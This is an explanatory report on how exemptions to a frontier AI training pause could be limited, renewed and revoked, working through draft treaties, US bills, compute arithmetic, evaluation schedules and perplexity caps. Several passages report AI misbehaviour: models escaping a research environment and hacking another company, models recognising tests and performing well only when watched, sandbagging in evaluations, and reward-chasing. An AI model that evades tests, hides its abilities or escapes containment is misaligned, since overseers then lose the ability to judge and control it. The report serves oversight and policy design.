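# Expiry, Renewal and Revocation of Exemptions to a Frontier AI Training Pause

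## How a training pause with exemptions would work

A frontier AI training pause is a binding rule that temporarily forbids training AI models above a stated size or capability. No government has such a rule in force, but researchers have drafted an international agreement that would impose one, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill for a national pause. An exemption is permission for a named training run, or a class of runs, that the pause would otherwise forbid. A pause of any length would probably have some exemptions, and someone must decide when each one ends, who may extend it, what justifies withdrawing it early, and who holds the model afterward.

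A developer that loses permission to train a model still has everything the training has produced up to that day, and a copy fits on a disk. This sets AI apart from most things that governments license, such as a factory's discharge of waste, which stops when the factory loses its permit.

### Training runs, weights and FLOP

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A computer sets the weights, rather than people choosing them by hand. It starts from arbitrary values, runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

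A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights. The term includes later stages such as fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), because they change the weights too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft of a pause so far, uses the same broad definition.

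Chips fail often in a run that uses tens of thousands of them, so engineers regularly save a copy of the weights and restart from the latest copy when something breaks. Engineers usually call these copies checkpoints, but this report calls them snapshots to avoid confusion with evaluation checkpoints, which are scheduled tests that a model in training must pass before the run may continue. A snapshot from the middle of a run is a working model, usually weaker than the finished one, and anyone who has it and suitable chips can use it or continue training it. A snapshot with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. An order to stop training therefore doesn't determine what happens to the snapshots already in storage.

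The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can state a FLOP total in advance, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But FLOP is a loose proxy for ability. On the historical trend the draft cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed ceiling allows stronger models as time passes.

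### An example run

A hypothetical run helps to give these quantities a scale. Suppose a developer wants to spend 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that peak. The daily output is then

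100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

and the whole run takes about 146 days. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour, the developer pays 4.8 million dollars a day and about 700 million in all.

The example's cluster size is a fairly safe assumption, since Scher and colleagues mention that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents already existed in 2025. The FLOP total is more of a guess, because many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their runs with confidence. For the openly released models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, roughly a hundredth of the example run.

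The rent can at least be checked against the price of the hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025, or about 31,000 each. Over four years of constant use, that is roughly 90 cents an hour per chip. The rent also has to cover electricity, buildings, networking and the owner's profit, so 2 dollars is plausible. But rents change, and every extra dollar per chip-hour adds 350 million dollars to the total.

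The duration is the least certain figure. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast. They call these settings realistic but optimistic. With the same settings scaled up, the example run would take 58 days and cost about $280 million. The FLOP total would not change, because their draft counts operations in whichever format gives the higher number, so a developer can't lower its count by using coarser arithmetic.

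### Why a pause would need exemptions

A compute ceiling applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Scher and colleagues would exempt some activities, including safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Safety evaluations are the difficult case, because they want the pause to gain time for research on making AI safe, and some of that research may require training large models.

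Exemptions are also the obvious political compromise between supporters and opponents of a pause. When the US bill was announced, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that a ban would forgo medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, called the idea a profound mistake (ITIF, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to such worries by stressing that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of his own hopes for medicine, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

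Exemptions reintroduce the risk that the pause is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to halt training before anyone produces a dangerous system, because afterwards they must control every use of that system as well as all further training. The risk from exemptions therefore depends largely on whether an authority can tell a safe, specialised training run from a general one. It probably can for a driving system of modest size. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that a developer describes as medical is harder to judge, because training on broad data at that scale tends to produce a model that is good at many other things. The limits of an exemption and the power to end it matter more when the distinction is less certain.

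### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that believes artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They published their draft in November 2025. They envisage a halt that could last decades, so Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration.

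Article III creates two bodies. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General approves and monitors training runs day to day, and either country can veto its decisions.

Article IV sorts training runs by total compute. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval, which sixteen H100s reach in about a week. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and for models that predate the agreement it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. These thresholds are deliberately low. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, an open model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft describes its thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

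To get a training run approved, a government must report it beforehand and supply the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors for the United States and for China must then agree in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list and small modifications that the Technical Body has cleared in advance. During the run, the Technical Body can demand snapshots of the model, including the final version. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, Article IV(2)(e) lets the Technical Body pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers it safe to continue.

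The draft calls the exemptions carve-outs and covers them in a single paragraph, Article IV(4). The Technical Body may authorise them for the purposes already mentioned and for other activities the Director-General considers safe, subject to the veto. A carve-out can allow a run above the banned threshold of 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. As worded, the rules on reporting, inspection and pause orders cover every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they would also bind carve-out holders.

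The draft's fifteen articles set no expiry date for exemptions, no test for renewing them and no rule for what happens to the weights once permission ends. The closest provision on weights is the duty to hand over snapshots on request, though the draft does provide for supervised destruction of chips. It also sets no maximum length for a pause order and gives developers no procedure for contesting one, so a run could stay paused indefinitely without anyone having decided to end it. These omissions may not be deliberate, since the draft focuses on the ban and leaves much of the detail to annexes that governments would negotiate later.

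Article III of the draft already has an expiry rule for emergency changes. The Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Drafters could apply the same rule to carve-outs, but with a longer period, since the example run would complete only about a fifth of its work in thirty days. It is also unclear whether an emergency cut in the general threshold would apply to a run that already has a carve-out, which would matter to a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

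Another version of the treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, differs on who must act. A carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, but an ordinary run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP counts as approved if the agency doesn't answer within thirty days, unless it gives notice that it needs longer. This version also sets no expiry date for carve-outs. The difference between the two texts matters for renewals too, because an overworked agency would extend exemptions without reviewing them if silence counted as consent, and would end runs it might have allowed to continue if renewal required written approval.

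### Two bills in the US Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar, would pause training first and require charters afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. On this account, the charters replace the pause instead of making exceptions to it, and it is hard to see who could grant an exemption while the department is still hiring.

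A company with a charter would still be in roughly the same position as an exemption holder, because it would remain subject to a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call adds that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model can acquire these traits partway through a training run that was lawful when it began.

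Companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the bill (H.R. 10538 in the House) would also give the head of the department complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The department head could also redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes, so the rules might change while a charter holder's training run is in progress.

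Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill mentions no term for a charter and no procedure for revoking one, but a summary that short would probably omit such details even if the bill included them. The summary does list penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. If the latter means dissolving the company, it would end every permission the company holds. The summary also lists two remedies for dangerous models: the agency would supervise the removal of particular capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

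Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower approach in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into the platform of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary. Possible triggers include a model's attempts to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, the loss of human control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order.

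The bill covers companies with at least 500 million dollars a year in AI revenue and, in general, models that took at least 100 million dollars' worth of computing power. It provides a power to suspend, but it imposes no pause and issues no permits, so there is nothing to renew. Politico gives no maximum duration for a suspension order and no rule for the weights. Fines run up to 20 million dollars a day, about four times what the example run costs in rent, so a developer could not treat them as a minor expense.

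The example run would cross the lines in these texts early.

| Line | Time from the start of the run | Rent paid by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring in the MIRI draft | 4 minutes | 14,000 dollars |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban in the MIRI draft | 7 hours | 1.4 million dollars |
| 10^25 operations: pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 days | 14 million dollars |
| 100 million dollars of computing: AI Kill Switch Act | 21 days | 100 million dollars |
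| End of the run | 146 days | 700 million dollars |

If the Kill Switch Act counts only money already spent, its shutdown power would not apply to a new model for the first three weeks. The other thresholds make little practical difference to a run of this size, because it would need permission under either scheme before it began.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass when it appeared, because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The November elections improved its chances somewhat. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the incoming Democratic majority's agenda, but that moderate Democrats have yet to show whether they will support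 the bill. Some advocates of regulation are also hesitant. According to Roll Call, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. Both bills will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

President Donald Trump is the larger obstacle. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A pause would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. But in July Politico described abrupt White House restrictions on the release of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. A government that dislikes regulation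 may still intervene case by case, which gives developers even less idea of when a restriction will end than a statute would.

The only current pauses are voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, can change it, and needs nobody's permission to resume.

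### The choices in order

Under a binding pause, the developer and a public authority would split those decisions. If the developer of the example run applied for an exemption, it would have to declare the run's purpose, chips and expected FLOP. The authority would then decide whether to grant the exemption and where to set its limit. The limit could be a date, a compute budget (the total FLOP the holder may use) or an evaluation checkpoint that the model must pass.

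Once training begins, the holder decides how often to save snapshots, and the authority decides how closely to monitor the run. By day 120, the run has used about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 82% of its total. If the run is behind schedule or the developer wants a larger model, the holder must either wind down or request a renewal, which extends the exemption beyond its first limit. Without a renewal, the exemption lapses, which means its term or budget has run out and nobody is at fault. The authority needs a rule on whether the chips must stop if it hasn't decided on a renewal by the last day.

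A failed test, an inspector or a whistleblower can also point to a possible problem well before the limit. The authority can then order a suspension, which temporarily halts the run while the authority establishes the facts. The holder pays 4.8 million dollars in rent for each idle day. After hearing from the holder, the authority either lets the run resume or revokes the exemption, ending it early.

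Whichever way an exemption ends, somebody has to stop the chips and account for every snapshot before any can be copied elsewhere. The authority then decides whether the developer may keep the weights, may use them only under conditions, must place them in escrow (with a third party or under divided keys, so that the developer cannot use them alone) or must destroy them. Any compensation is settled last. A developer that loses its exemption on day 73 has paid about 350 million dollars in rent, and whether it can recover any of that depends on the terms of the exemption, national law and sometimes an investment treaty.

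## Setting the limit of an exemption by date, compute budget or evaluation checkpoint

The choice between a date, a compute budget and an evaluation checkpoint matters because the holder can vary four quantities in a training run:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, 40% in the example run.

### A date

An expiry date limits how long a developer can train under an exemption, but not how much compute it uses or how capable the model becomes. Anyone can check whether a date has been met, because an inspector only has to find out whether the chips are still training after it passes. Chips that stop when their licence runs out would make even that check unnecessary.

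The holder can do more training before the last day by raising the other three quantities. Suppose the authority allows the example run 146 days, and the developer then rents 200,000 H100-equivalents. It finishes the planned 5 × 10^26 FLOP on day 73, still for 700 million dollars, because it rents twice the chips for half the time. If it trains for the remaining 73 days, it reaches 10^27 FLOP. If it also uses 8-bit arithmetic and raises utilisation to 50%, the optimistic settings that Scher and colleagues assume for small clusters, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is five times what it told the authority, but it still complies with the exemption, which sets only an end date.

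Extra chips are hard to hide from an authority that can monitor electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling and networking, and another 100,000 would double that. Changing the arithmetic format barely affects electricity use, so the authority needs the training code or the chips' own logs to detect it. The authority could also cap chip-hours, at about 350 million for the example run, but this would only limit added hardware, not better use of the same hardware.

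An expiry date also gives the holder a reason to hurry, which is awkward in a system meant to encourage caution. If an exemption ends on a set date, a developer that stops for two days to look into an odd result loses 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Under a compute budget, it would lose only the two days' rent on its hardware.

### A compute budget

A compute budget fixes the total computation the holder may use for training. If the holder doubles its chips, the exemption ends on day 73 instead of day 146, and the holder gets no extra training. But the authority and the holder have to agree on what computation to count and how to count it.

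The European Commission worked through both questions in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so providers need a way to estimate their totals. The guidelines accept two methods. One applies the formula above to the hardware. The other starts from the model's design. A standard language model needs about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections:

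FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

By this count, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with 2 trillion weights on about 42 trillion tokens. An authority should ask for the chip logs as well as the declared model and data, so that it can compare the compute each implies. If the logs imply 7 × 10^26 FLOP and the declared model and data account for 5 × 10^26, the holder has to explain the remaining 2 × 10^26.

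The Commission asks for compute estimates accurate to within 30%. That is usually enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. But 30% of the example run is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 44 days of training, so a hard limit would need metered counts instead of estimates.

The AI Act counts computation used for activities meant to improve the model before release. It names pre-training (the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. By the same principle, reinforcement learning should count too. Much of its computation generates attempts for a grader to score, so a count based only on pre-training text would miss it. Chips also tend to run well below 40% utilisation while generating text, so an inspector who multiplied chip-hours by a flat 40% would overstate the computation used in this stage.

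Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating it takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so 10 trillion tokens from a model with a trillion weights take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4% of the example budget. This amount is small, but a holder can easily leave it out of the compute count by generating the data before the exemption begins or buying it from a company that has no exemption to account for. The authority would have to check where the training data came from as well as how the chips were used.

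Failed restarts raise the opposite problem, since they use computation without improving the model. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, the example run would suffer about 47 a day. If each one forced the developer to repeat five minutes of work, the cluster would lose nearly four hours a day, or 16% of its output. Counting all computation and granting a somewhat larger budget to cover these losses is safer than excluding them, because the authority would not have to judge which work was wasted. If failed restarts were excluded, a developer could label a promising side branch as one and keep the snapshot.

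Later fine-tuning is the largest gap in a compute limit. If the count stops when the main run stops, a holder can finish at 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP and then improve the model for months. The Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so the compute it uses counts toward the same total. Under its guidelines, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the example run, that threshold would be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is far too much for an exemption to leave uncounted.

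A holder could also split a training run across sites to get around its compute budget. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that distributed training might let a developer build a dangerous model across several clusters, each small enough to be lawful on its own. An authority that meters only the declared data centre would miss the computing done elsewhere. A company-wide account of computing use would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company divides its computing among different uses, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. If a holder's training share falls while its research share grows by the same amount, an auditor could check whether the research computing is being used for training.

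### Better methods make a fixed budget worth more

Even a perfect count says little about ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Engineers express this as effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP × g^t,

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the time in years. At the older estimate of g = 3, a fixed budget is worth about 1.5 times as much after 146 days and 243 times as much after five years.

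Barnett cites newer estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60, the same budget would be worth five times as much by the end of the example run and nearly 800 million times as much after five years, though the five-year figure is not a forecast. The range is wide partly because researchers infer the rate indirectly. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the trend in models' abilities and data on the computation behind each model to estimate statistically how much of the gain came from more computation and how much from better software. Developers rarely publish the computation figures, so the share from better software is uncertain.

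Other evidence points toward the faster end. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Growth sped up around April 2024, as reasoning models and reinforcement learning spread. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

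The most direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, replies that the very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. The example run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 30. A developer with Anthropic's methods would therefore have used as much compute by then as most of this year's Claude models needed, with 116 days of the run left.

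California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish argues that such a threshold misses capable models. By his account, it left the Hugging Face break-in of July outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June. The company believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and that the lower threshold might affect it more than most, which makes its recommendation somewhat more credible.

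This is the best argument for attaching an expiry date to every exemption's compute budget. If a budget is left unspent for a year, its effective size grows even though nobody decided to increase it. To keep the effective size constant, the authority would have to cut 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^26 if g is 3, or to 8 × 10^24 if g is 60. It can't know which cut is right, but an expiry date at least requires it to review the budget. The growth matters less once a run is under way, provided the holder keeps to the methods it declared at the start. Scher and colleagues' list of approved techniques would have that effect if inspectors could enforce it.

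### An evaluation checkpoint

The alternative is to test snapshots of the model for the dangerous abilities that the authority cares about. This limit takes account of gains in those abilities whether they come from better methods, better data or extra chips.

Companies' safety frameworks offer some guidance on how to space evaluations. The early ones set the intervals by effective compute. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's policy of the same year at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's framework of 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Spacing tests by ratio makes sense because abilities tend to grow with the logarithm of compute, but it puts the longest gap at the end of the run, when the model is most capable. If testing began at 10^25 FLOP, a doubling rule would require tests of the example run on days 3, 6, 12, 23,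 47 and 94, but none during the last 52 days, when the run would use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the doubling rule and linked its tests to deployment. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed shared norms for evaluating the strongest models by the time anyone first uses them, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period between the end of training and a model's first use in AI research. Tying checks to first use suits a company that controls its own model throughout, but it suits an exemption less well because by then the run is over and the weights exist.

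Test results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities. A reasoning model does better when it can work on a problem for longer, so the authority has to set a compute limit per question. A snapshot from pre-training is harder to test because it hasn't yet had the reinforcement learning that brings out much of its ability. A fair test would first give the snapshot some brief further training, and the authority would have to decide whether that counts against the exemption's compute budget.

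A developer that wants to pass can prompt the model badly, skip that extra training or let test questions leak into the training data. The authority can run the tests itself on questions the developer has never seen. The model's own behaviour is harder to control for. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests will pass when it should fail. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's recent disclosures, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had both the best alignment score and the highest test awareness of four recent models, so its good score may partly reflect that awareness. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Pachocki expects test awareness to increase in the next generation.

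Even without concealment, the tests are becoming less informative. The evaluation group METR reported in November that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If every strong model passes a test, or every one fails it, the test cannot distinguish a checkpoint from which training may continue from one at which it should stop.

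### False alarms when tests repeat

More frequent tests shorten the gaps but produce more mistakes. Suppose the authority tests the example run ten times, once per 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that each test has a 5% chance of failing a harmless model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The real figure is probably lower, because evaluators would reuse some questions and the snapshots come from one model, so a quirk that skews the first test's result would often skew the second's. But the figure would still be well above 5%.

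Clinical trials have the same problem. Doctors want to look at results early so that they can stop giving patients a useless or harmful drug, but every look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that ten looks at accumulating data, each at the usual 5% level, raise the overall false-positive rate to about 19%. Pocock's 1977 design keeps the overall rate at 5% by applying the same stricter threshold to every look, about 1% if there are ten. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design makes it almost impossible to stop early and leaves the last look close to the ordinary 5%. In 1983, Lan and DeMets generalised both designs with a method in which researchers decide beforehand how fast to use up the total allowance for error, but need not fix the number of looks.

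An authority could set an overall allowance for false alarms, as drug trials do for false positives, and use little of it on the first snapshots, which are the weakest and least likely to be dangerous. The allowance shouldn't be as strict as in a drug trial, where a false positive puts a useless drug on the market. A false alarm in a training run halts work for some days, which is a less serious error than passing a dangerous model.

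A simple calculation shows the trade-off. It assumes that test scores follow a bell curve and that a dangerous model scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above a harmless one. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, evaluators miss the dangerous model about 20% of the time. To bring the false-alarm rate for all ten tests down to 5%, they must lower the rate per test to about 0.5%, which makes them miss the dangerous model 53% of the time.

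Retesting works better. If the evaluators keep the 5% threshold but order a second, independent test after any failure, and act only if the model fails both, the chance of a false alarm over ten rounds falls to about 2.5%, and they miss a dangerous model 35% of the time. The gain comes from the extra data, and depends on the second test being different from the first. Holding the run during the retest is also affordable. At a 5% threshold, the ten initial tests produce half a false alarm per run on average. If each one idles the cluster for a week, the expected cost is about 17 million dollars, or 2.4% of the rent.

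### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward a measure that lies somewhere between counting operations and testing abilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, averaged over N tokens of text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it).

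Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives equal probability to two tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 2, and a better predictor has a lower one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training ever better predictors, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors.

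Pachocki also proposed that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects further transformative abilities, though he doesn't know which, when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra stands at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732, so one or two more drops of that size would reach this range. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may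 become, with safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity would have advantages for setting an exemption's limit. Evaluators can measure it on any snapshot during pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't top out as benchmarks do. It also reflects improvements in pre-training methods, which a FLOP count does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a pure compute measure for that reason.

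Perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would put them nearer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. Mowshowitz adds that the choice of data changes the score, and that OpenAI admits to having little text that its models had not already seen. These objections matter less for a single exemption, since the authority would compare snapshots of one model on one secret set of texts.

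Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. Kaplan made the case with OpenAI's own curve and scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which 机器之心 lists:

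| Model | Pre-training loss on OpenAI's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly the stronger model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's separate scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a floor under a model's abilities but no ceiling.

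Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by altering the final phase of pre-training, adding a second training objective or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a worse score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are better placed to catch a lie than to catch these changes to training.

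Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pre-training would make AI less safe by pushing laboratories toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. He considers these more dangerous because a flaw in the reward can teach a model to chase scores. He cites misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is the weakest part of his reply, because four models from one company aren't enough to separate the effect of size from the other differences between them. Kaplan also acknowledges that the model with the best score was the most aware of being in a test, and he concedes OpenAI's opposite worry, that stronger pre-training lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning.

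An independent estimate supports the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models openly released from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted their ECI scores to release date and the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining pace is 35% to 75% of the original. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to closed models, particularly if a cap left reinforcement learning as the main way to improve, because developers would then put more effort into it and the cap would slow them even less.

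Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working in the laboratories would check the figures. His argument implies that an authority could also use loss to check the capability score. If loss sets a floor on capability, a snapshot that scores well below what its loss predicts can probably do more than the tests showed, either because the developer tested it badly or because the model held back.

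### Whichever limit comes first

Each limit leaves something uncontrolled, so an authority can impose all three and end the exemption when the holder reaches any of them. One chemicals treaty already uses five-year terms, and another uses tonnage quotas, which are similar to compute budgets.

Suppose the example run's exemption ends on day 170, limits compute to 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and requires a test after every 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips sit idle for two days during each test. The run needs nine tests before its planned end, which delays the end from day 146 to day 164 and raises rent by $86 million, or about 12%. The table shows how the rule would work if the run didn't go as planned.

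| What happens | Which limit ends the run | Day | FLOP used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | None | 164 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| The holder doubles its chips and keeps training | Budget | 100 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| Only half the chips arrive | Date | 170 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| A false alarm idles the chips for a week | Date | 170 | just under 5.0 × 10^26 |
| A new method triples efficiency after the fourth test | Only a test could | 164 at the latest | up to 5.0 × 10^26 |
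| The model hides its abilities in every test | None before the planned end | 164 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The compute budget is the main safeguard against a holder adding chips. With a date limit alone, the holder in the second row could have reached 1.16 × 10^27 FLOP by day 170. Spacing the tests by FLOP also helps in that case, because a monthly schedule would have allowed twice as much training between tests.

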